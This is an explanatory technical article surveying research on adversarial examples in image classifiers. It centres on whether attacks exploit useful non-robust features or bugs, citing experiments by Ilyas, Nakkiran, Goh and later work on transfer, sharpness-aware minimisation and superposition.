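In a toy example, each input consists of two numbers, A and B, and an attacker can change each by at most 0.1. The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. A is also always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can lower this to 0.7 by moving A 0.1 away from the label. B is 0.05 times the label, so its sign is always right. Dividing B by 0.05 rescales it to unit variance and gives it a usefulness of 1. But the attacker can flip B's sign by changing 0.05 to −0.05 or the reverse, which lowers its usefulness to −1.

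| | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Clean accuracy if used alone | Robust accuracy if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

Standard training favours B because the simplest loss function in the paper falls in proportion to a feature's usefulness and has no term for what an attacker could do. Adversarial training would favour A because it minimises the loss after the attack.

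Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that shows where the difference comes from. For a linear feature, a weighted sum of the input values with weights a,

$$\text{usefulness under attack}=\text{usefulness}-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The numerator is how far an attacker can move the weighted sum per unit of budget, and the denominator is the sum's standard deviation across the data. Feature A has a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.1 can shift it by 0.1 standard deviations. Feature B has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the same budget can shift it by 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations. A linear feature is therefore fragile when its standard deviation is small compared with the budget.

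Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in CIFAR-10, using the task of telling trucks from frogs. He took the main directions in which the pictures vary, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and treated each as a feature. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. He got a feature that was both by adding up many fine patterns that each predicted very little.

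### Datasets built from a network's own features

A network's features are much harder to separate than A and B, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to estimate which features are robust. They treated the numbers produced by a network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer combines into an answer, as the network's features.

To build their robust dataset, they ran a training picture x through an adversarially trained network and recorded its features. They then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of another, randomly chosen training picture until its features nearly matched those of x. They gave the result the label of x. Features that the robust network does not use should keep roughly the values they had in the random starting picture, so those features should no longer predict the label.

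The non-robust dataset came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. Its images still look like the random starting images, so most of the labels look wrong to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues then used standard training to fit new networks to both CIFAR-10 versions and tested them on ordinary photographs. The perturbation budgets are ℓ2 distances.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 (%) |
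|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a network that resists many attacks, although it never trained on attacked pictures. Extreme vulnerability is therefore not always a result of standard training, but also depends on the data. The results were the same when the new network's architecture differed from the original's, so the altered pictures do not merely encode the original network's weights.

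The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the altered pictures look different from ordinary photographs. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was about 62 per cent on held-out altered pictures and about 48 per cent on ordinary ones. The filtering was also incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that robust datasets still contain non-robust features.

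The non-robust dataset also has a limitation, because an ordinary network presumably uses both robust and non-robust features, and matching its features can carry over some of both. A cleaner test needed images in which only the non-robust features could match the label.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

For this test, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to perturb each photograph in the training set until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen target class. They then stored the perturbed photograph in a new training set with the target class as its label. For example, they labeled a photograph of a dog "cat" after perturbing it so that the network classified it as a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabeled photographs and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

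The perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, each had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, or about two of the 256 levels per colour value if spread evenly. Someone looking through the new training set would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels. If the perturbations exploited arbitrary quirks of the original network, the new network would learn those quirks and do no better than chance on real photographs.

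Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target dataset, each picture gets a random target. In the fixed-target dataset, the target is the next class on the list, so the target for every cat is "deer" and for every dog is "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine larger ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

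| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Adversarial examples, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

All of these figures are far above random guessing among the classes. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 classes in Restricted ImageNet, so accuracy there may depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs.

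The toy case shows why the fixed-target result is the stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Fixed targets reverse every label, so an input with y = +1 now has the label −1. The attacker changes B from 0.05 to −0.05, and B then predicts the new label perfectly. A barely changes, so it now disagrees with the new label 90 per cent of the time. A network could learn the new labels by using B or by predicting the opposite of A. On unmodified inputs with the true labels, using B is always right, but predicting the opposite of A is right only 10 per cent of the time. Good accuracy on the ordinary test set must therefore come from B.

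In the CIFAR-10 version, a network that had learned only what a person can see would label cats as "deer". When Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network against both sets of labels, it matched the true labels 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted labels 16.2 per cent. They then rebuilt the dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change under such small perturbations. This time the new network matched the true labels only 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted labels 65.5 per cent. So a network does learn the visible pattern when the perturbation contains little that helps it predict the label.

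The 43.7 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on non-robust features, because the new network had to learn them while the visible content of every picture suggested a different class from its label. Other studies have replicated the result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports accuracies of 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. Mouton and colleagues used random targets on medical images and got 59 per cent on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images (chance is 11 per cent), and 82 per cent on their chest X-rays (chance is 50 per cent).

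### Could robust features have leaked in?

The random-target experiment has a loophole, which Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. When labels are random, this feature starts out uncorrelated with them. If the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the target, the correlation becomes 0.1. A network trained on thousands of pictures could pick up even this very weak correlation, and it would then use a robust feature to classify real cats and dogs correctly.

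Goh tested this with ten linear features from a robust linear model, one per CIFAR-10 class. A linear classifier trained on the random-target dataset using only these features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set, where chance is 10 per cent. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent, not the 88 per cent Goh uses for comparison, which is for Restricted ImageNet. The ten features can therefore account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The true share could be larger, since a deep network might find robust features that a linear model can't. But Goh required robustness only at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, half the budget used to build the dataset, so some of his features may be less robust than the experiment needs.

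With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81 per cent, below chance. If cats and dogs swap labels, the feature in the example has a correlation of −1 with the new labels before the attack and −0.9 after it, so a network that relied on it would get ordinary pictures wrong. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they built the fixed-target dataset partly to rule out this kind of leakage, and Goh accepts that the result on that dataset is plausibly due mostly to non-robust features.

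Goh also objects to the definition itself. Suppose A from the toy case is combined equally with a third number that is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The rescaled mixture has a usefulness of about 0.57. An attacker can move the noise by ten standard deviations, which lowers the mixture's usefulness to about −6.6. Under the definition, the mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from A, which is robust.

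Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. If the mixtures were the explanation, the attack would reverse only the noise, and A would still indicate the original class. A network trained on the resulting images would then learn to associate A with the wrong class and would fail on ordinary photographs. The experiment is therefore more convincing than the definition it was meant to support, and Goh considers finding a better definition an open problem.

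### How can faint noise teach a network about cats?

A mathematical account of the experiment comes from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They study a network with one hidden layer and two classes, and assume that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two of them overlap much when one treats them as lists of numbers. Earlier work had shown that such a network, after long training, divides its inputs with a flat boundary:

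$$f(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle .$$

The network compares a new picture z with every training picture xₙ. Each one counts in favour of its own label yₙ, with a positive weight λₙ. The best attack towards a target label t moves the picture straight across this boundary:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

The perturbation η is a weighted sum of all the training pictures, with one class added and the other subtracted. It might look like noise to a person because thousands of pictures overlap in it, but it still contains information about the classes.

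When a new network trains on perturbed pictures with random labels, both the visible pictures and the perturbations shape its decision boundary. The visible pictures' effects mostly cancel out because their labels are random, while the perturbations' effects add up because they all push in a consistent direction. For a test picture that is slightly similar to all the training pictures, the perturbations' share of the effect therefore grows with the size of the training set. With enough training pictures, the new network gives the same answer as one trained on correct labels. The exceptions are mainly test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures.

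This explains how learning from wrong labels is possible, but it covers less than the experiments do. Kumano and colleagues do not consider whether the patterns in a perturbation are robust or non-robust. Their main theorem also assumes random labels, and they need a further assumption for reversed labels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the restriction on the pictures and proves a similar result for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough.

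### Why one attack fools many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture, which suggests that attacks don't exploit only the quirks of one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this transfer happens because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network also reverses them in others.

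Ilyas et al. (2019) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features. They trained five architectures on a fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50, and used each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs as a sign of how easily it learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture normally and counted how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that had learned more from the dataset were fooled more often. Five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity between them could produce the same trend. However, the trend also held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen answer. It also fits a later result. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports that perturbations designed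 not to transfer are useless for training a new network.

If networks share features, they should often share their wrong answers too. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, checked which wrong answer a second network gave when it was fooled by adversarial examples made for the first. It was usually the same as the first network's. The more often a network was fooled, the more often it made the same mistake, with a correlation above 0.99, although this is partly automatic because each shared mistake also counts as a time the network was fooled. On STL-10, a dataset of slightly larger photographs than CIFAR-10, about 20 per cent of the adversarial examples from one type of attack led to a different wrong answer even in a network with the same architecture and starting weights.

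Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can contain features of two classes at once, and that different networks weight those features differently. To test this, they perturbed pictures so that one network classified them as, for example, "dog" and another as "frog". They made two training sets from these pictures, one labelled with the first network's answers and the other with the second's. When both networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, new ResNet-18s trained on the two sets classified 50.1 and 59.2 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so the same perturbations did contain usable features of both classes.

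In one exception, the two attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and the labels came from the VGG-16. A new ResNet-18 scored 10.2 per cent, which is chance, while a new VGG-type network scored 71.0 per cent on the same data. Waseda and colleagues count every score as above chance, but this result suggests that some features in a perturbation are easy for one architecture to learn and nearly useless to another.

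Transfer also depends on features that are harder to flip. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that attacks made against a robust network transfer better to ordinary networks than attacks made against an ordinary one, though the advantage shrinks if the robust network was trained with too large a perturbation budget. This suggests that networks share robust features at least as widely as non-robust ones, and that the two kinds of features are less separate in a real network than A and B are in the toy case.

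### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple task in which they can calculate vulnerability exactly. The inputs of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in d dimensions. The clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix Σ, and their centres are at μ and −μ:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \Sigma).$$

The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small difference there is informative. In effect, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations, whereas an ℓ2 attacker measures it in raw units.

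Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best classifier gives the second coordinate 125 times the weight of the first and is right 99.6 per cent of the time. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can shift the second coordinate by five standard deviations, which cuts accuracy to about 2.6 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84 per cent of the time without an attack and 82 per cent with one.

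Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for an attacker who pays a penalty, set by a constant C, for larger perturbations. The attack adds

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

to the loss. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, so that standard deviations and raw units agree. With C = 2 and two directions that each have a variance of 1, for example, the added loss is 6. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6 instead, it is about 36, nearly all of it from the direction with less variation.

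They also work out what adversarial training learns in this model. It finds the same centres but a different covariance,

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget, at least while the budget is small. The added multiple of the identity matrix I makes the classifier act as if narrow directions were wider than they are. In the two-coordinate example, setting 1/λ to 0.01 reduces the weight of the second coordinate from 125 times that of the first to about four times. Clean accuracy falls from 99.6 to 89 per cent, while accuracy under the 0.1 attack rises from 2.6 to 78 per cent.

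Robustness reduces accuracy here because the narrow direction contains information that the wide one lacks. Ilyas and colleagues show that this trade-off is not inevitable by describing another simple task, where adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that standard training misses.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that in a simple Gaussian task, a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect accuracy on clean data, even if the attack leaves nearly all the training data effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model shows how useful features can be fragile, but the evidence that networks rely on such features comes from the experiments with relabelled pictures.

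### What the study does not claim

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes adversarial vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features", and its title suggests that bugs play no part. In their replies to critics, Engstrom and colleagues list two claims they did not mean to make.

Ilyas et al. argue that fixing bugs would not be enough to make networks robust, because attacks could still exploit useful features. They do not claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs. Overfitting to a small sample, for example, can also make a network vulnerable, and Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations seem to exploit bugs of some kind.

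They also do not claim that the dataset alone is responsible. A dataset may contain non-robust features that only some architectures can learn, in which case the same data would make some networks more vulnerable than others. The gap between the 10.2 and 71.0 per cent that Waseda and colleagues found for two architectures on the same pictures illustrates how large this effect could be.

This narrower version of the thesis is well supported. The fixed-target experiment shows that standard attacks alter patterns that help classify new photographs. It does not establish what share of all adversarial examples work this way.

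### From the same distribution to a different one

A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on an individual picture. In *Natural Jammers* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued that non-robust features mislead ordinary networks on some unaltered photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Of these, 10.0 per cent were classified correctly only by the standard network, and 4.3 per cent only by the adversarially trained one. Zhang and colleagues call the second group "jammed".

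When Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from the jammed photographs, the standard network classified 31.8 per cent of them correctly. This fits the idea that fine detail had caused its errors, but some recovery was inevitable because its accuracy on these photographs was zero by definition. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs. Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail of a jammed photograph to another picture, which took on the wrong label only 0.17 per cent of the time. This complicates their explanation, because the detail seems to cause errors only in combination with the rest of the original photograph.

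These photographs come from the same source as the training data. Ilyas and colleagues also stay within one distribution in their main experiments, where they test the new networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet photographs.

Eric Wallace, another of the critics, had shown that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data. In reply, Engstrom and colleagues describe a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn to associate green with frogs, and would get some ordinary test pictures right because frogs do tend to appear against green. Success on the ordinary test set therefore shows that a pattern is predictive there, but not that it belongs to the object.

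Ilyas and colleagues ran one small check outside the original test set. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs that Recht and colleagues had built to see whether accuracy on CIFAR-10 carries over. The network trained with fixed targets scored 44 per cent, about the same as on the original test set, and the one trained with random targets scored 55 per cent, down from 63. Both did better than the usual linear trend between the two test sets predicts, though that trend comes mostly from much more accurate networks. The non-robust features were therefore still useful on this new set of photographs. But CIFAR-10.1 differs only mildly from CIFAR-10, with no fog, drawings or unusual backgrounds.

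In their comment on the study, Gilmer and Hendrycks called for a definition of robustness that goes beyond small perturbations. Mouton and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind, using corrupted medical images. Ordinary networks, which could use all the features, lost accuracy in much the same way as networks trained only on non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues plausibly attribute both declines to non-robust features, but similar declines could have different causes. The corruptions were artificial, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. They did not test scans from other hospitals, where the fine patterns might remain even if other cues changed.

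## Which adversarial examples do such patterns not explain?

Some attacks may be adversarial bugs, which succeed without changing any pattern that helps to classify real photographs. Training tests a network's classifications only on the training pictures, so small regions of inputs that the network classifies arbitrarily may remain close to almost any picture.

### Attacks designed not to transfer

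Nakkiran built adversarial bugs by changing what the attack program minimises. For a picture x with true label y and a target label t, his program searches within the budget for a picture x′ that makes this sum small:

$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term falls as the prediction of the attacked network f moves towards the target label, and the second is lower when ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still predict the true label. If the target is "cat", a pattern that really occurs in cats should push all eleven networks towards "cat", so the second term penalises it, and the patterns that remain should mislead only f.

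He tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which trains a new network on attacked images labelled with the class that follows their true class in the list.

| | Ordinary PGD | Non-transferable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the original network (%) | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Attack succeeds on a newly trained network (%) | 52.1 | 0.8 |
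| Network trained on the attacked pictures: agreement with true labels (%) | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| The same network: agreement with shifted labels (%) | 40.4 | 75.9 |

The non-transferable attack worked almost as well on its original target, but the new network learned nothing about real photographs from the perturbations. It learned to call visible cats "deer", as its labels implied. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated this and added a version with random targets, so that the visible picture was not consistently paired with any one wrong class. In that version, accuracy on real photographs was 11.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

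In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that these adversarial examples are bugs and argue that the result strengthens their explanation of transfer. Removing transfer also removed whatever a new network could learn from the examples, and when they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learnability against transfer, it fell on the existing trend line. They also point out that in their own fixed-target experiment, the new network agreed with the true labels more often than with the shifted ones, which a slight leak of useful patterns would not explain. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD run supports them less on this point, because the network agreed with the shifted labels more often (40.4 per cent) than with the true ones (23.7 per cent). With an ℓ2 attack, it agreed more often with the true labels (33.2 per cent) than with the shifted ones (27.3 per cent). How strongly a new network prefers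 the faint patterns therefore depends on the attack, although 23.7 per cent agreement with the true labels is still too high for a network that learned only the visible pictures.

### Fragile networks from robust data

Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. In a toy dataset by Nakkiran, every picture is either black (−1) or white (+1) with random noise of at most 0.1 per pixel, and 10 per cent of the pictures have the wrong label. If a classifier were based only on overall brightness, its output would not change under any perturbation of less than 0.9 per pixel.

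Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. His explanation is that a network must change its answer very steeply to fit a wrong label among correctly labelled pictures, which makes it fragile elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues count the example partly in favour of their view, because the network stays robust without the label noise or the overfitting. The data matter here because some labels are wrong, not because the pictures contain a useful pattern that an attacker can reverse.

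Even a network that has never trained on data can be sensitive to small changes. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proves this for several designs with random weights. In the simplest case, the first layer connects to all d inputs, and the network's activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's. Unless the output is exactly zero, some change of relative length at most

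$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}$$

flips its sign, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs and τ = 10, this guarantees a successful change of at most 18 per cent of the picture's length, with a probability of about 91 per cent. For a uniformly mid-grey picture, that is an ℓ2 distance of 5, or ten times the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used. The bound shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the theorem explains why high-dimensional networks can be sensitive, but not why trained ones fail at such small budgets.

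Training itself may add fragility. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient-based training of networks with one hidden layer favours non-robust solutions even where robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds the same for clustered data and shows that the resulting networks still classify new data well. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proposes a mechanism in which training merges several features into an average that a smaller perturbation can disrupt. These are proofs about small networks and simple data.

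### Measuring which weakness an attack uses

Nakkiran showed that bugs exist, but his attack had to look for them. To see how often ordinary attacks exploit them, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares the answers of four further networks before and after an attack. The four have the same architecture and training as the attacked network but different starting weights. Let f̄ be the average of their output probabilities. The score of an attack that turns x, with label y, into x′, with label t, is

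$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the networks' answers for ordinary pictures of the two classes. Suppose this average is 0.8 for dogs and cats. If an attack on a dog moves the answers by 0.04, its score is 0.05, and the attack has fooled one network while barely affecting the others. A score near 1 means that the attack also changes the other networks' answers by about as much as the average difference between dogs and cats.

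The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.05. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a chosen target.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training (%) | Sharpness-aware minimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4 | 9.2 |
| 3/255 | 32.3 | 8.0 |
| 5/255 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With standard training, about half of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget, 1/255, but almost none were bugs at 8/255. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of the pictures correctly at 1/255, so bugs affected at most about 17 per cent of all test pictures at that budget.

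Bugs still exist at the budget in the last row, since Nakkiran's attack also used 8/255 and succeeded on 98.6 per cent of its attempts. A more plausible explanation for that row is that PGD follows the steepest path to its target, and once the budget is large enough, that path runs through patterns the other networks also use. The score measures only the weakness an attack ends up exploiting, even when others are available.

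A separate test in the paper also supports the distinction. It applied the random changes used in training, such as small crops, rotations and shifts of colour, to pictures attacked with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time and returned to the true label 4.5 per cent of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to the true label 85.7 per cent of the time. Bugs therefore seem to occupy small regions that such changes easily move a picture out of.

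This suggests a way to remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change v to the weights themselves:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|v\|<r}L(w+v,x,y)\Big].$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. Against image perturbations of size 1/255, SAM cut the share of bugs from 51.4 to 9.2 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. At 8/255, robust accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. These scores suggest a different effect from the one proposed in earlier work, which was that SAM makes networks learn more robust features.

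The paper also estimated the smallest change needed to alter the patterns that the other networks recognise. This change averaged 0.013 per colour value, or about 3/255, both with and without SAM. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255. SAM thus protects mainly against bugs and leaves the useful patterns as fragile as before.

Adversarial training reduces both weaknesses but doesn't eliminate either. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept a robust accuracy of 61.6 per cent, and 26.1 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.05. With standard training that share was only 0.1 per cent, but far more attacks succeeded.

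The score counts anything that identically trained networks have in common as a feature of the data, so it misclassifies any weakness they share because of their training method.

### Are the patterns useful to other learning methods?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features depend on the learning method. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise.

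Li and colleagues trained a network with each of the four methods on the robust and non-robust datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. For the methods without labels, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation. They then divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not "real" features.

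This comparison is flawed because the visible content matches the label in the robust dataset but not in the non-robust dataset, where pictures still show the randomly chosen photographs they started from. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to represent a faint pattern instead of the visible object, so the linear classifier probably receives a description of an object that doesn't match the label.

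Li and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They attacked the contrastive network to build a dataset of its non-robust features, starting from random noise instead of photographs. Contrastive learning on this dataset reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, but supervised learning reached only 18.7 per cent and masked image modelling 10.1 per cent, which is chance level. Even without a competing photograph, the patterns that contrastive learning used were of little use to the other two methods.

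Attacks also transferred poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Examples that maximised the contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. A simpler version of the attack, which only pushes a picture's internal representation away from the original, transferred better. It lowered accuracy to 33.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for a direct attack on the classifier.

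These results limit what "a feature of the data" can mean, but they do not overturn the fixed-target experiment. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to training pictures so that a network learns to associate it with a label. Unlike such a mark, the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found help a network classify unaltered photographs, which is all that the group's definition of usefulness requires. Whether a network learns to use these patterns depends on its training method as well as on the data.

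Li and colleagues' second objection concerns the robust dataset. They found that a model trained on it in the standard way had a robust accuracy of only 12.4 per cent at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training on the original photographs. Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

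In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, only 6.4 per cent of the successful attacks on the network with 2.0 per cent robust accuracy scored below 0.05, so most were exploiting shared patterns. Bugs were an obvious alternative explanation for the gap, since training on a dataset that lacks fragile patterns need not protect a network against bugs. The paper then used this network to build a second "robust" dataset, whose pictures looked much more like those of the non-robust dataset than those of the first robust one. It concludes that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which standard training can pick out again. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how common bugs are.

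### Storing more concepts than dimensions

A third account concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each concept it recognises, such as "wheel", has its own direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles. A network that represents more than 512 concepts can let their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Papers on superposition call these concepts "features", meaning parts of the network's internal description rather than the useful functions of the picture that Ilyas and colleagues define.

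Suppose concept j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, and each direction has length 1. When the network reads off the strength of concept j, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Interference from other concepts can add up. If "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other concepts, a picture that fully activates three of them adds 0.15 to the reading for "cat", and the network can learn to ignore values that small. An attacker who raises the activation of all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5. The perturbation would look like noise because it contains a little of many unrelated concepts.

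*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation after finding that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more concepts per dimension. It extended the explanation to real networks only tentatively. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing superposition affects vulnerability and whether changing vulnerability affects superposition. Their toy networks compress 100 inputs into 20 internal units, then reconstruct them. When inputs are sparser, meaning more of them are zero at any given time, more concepts can share the units with little reconstruction error. Making the inputs sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training lowered both, and average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks they examined as in the robust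 ones.

Researchers cannot directly measure superposition in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of active concepts. The activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s was easier to rebuild than that of an ordinary one, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active concepts in the last stage from 126 to 351.

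The first result fits the feature account equally well. A network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer concepts to store, so its activity should be easier to rebuild whether or not interference caused its vulnerability. The second result is mixed, because a simpler one-step attack raised the number only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes without a way to change it directly in a real network.

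Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived a more specific prediction. Their toy network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it to m dimensions with a matrix W, and compares the result with a direction w for each class. The best ℓ2 attack from class j to class t is

$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_t-w_j),$$

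which changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two. PGD found nearly this attack. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, was between 0.92 and 0.97, against about zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

The toy network also offers a different explanation of transfer, which is that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their concepts similarly. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their concepts differently, and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98 per cent of the time.

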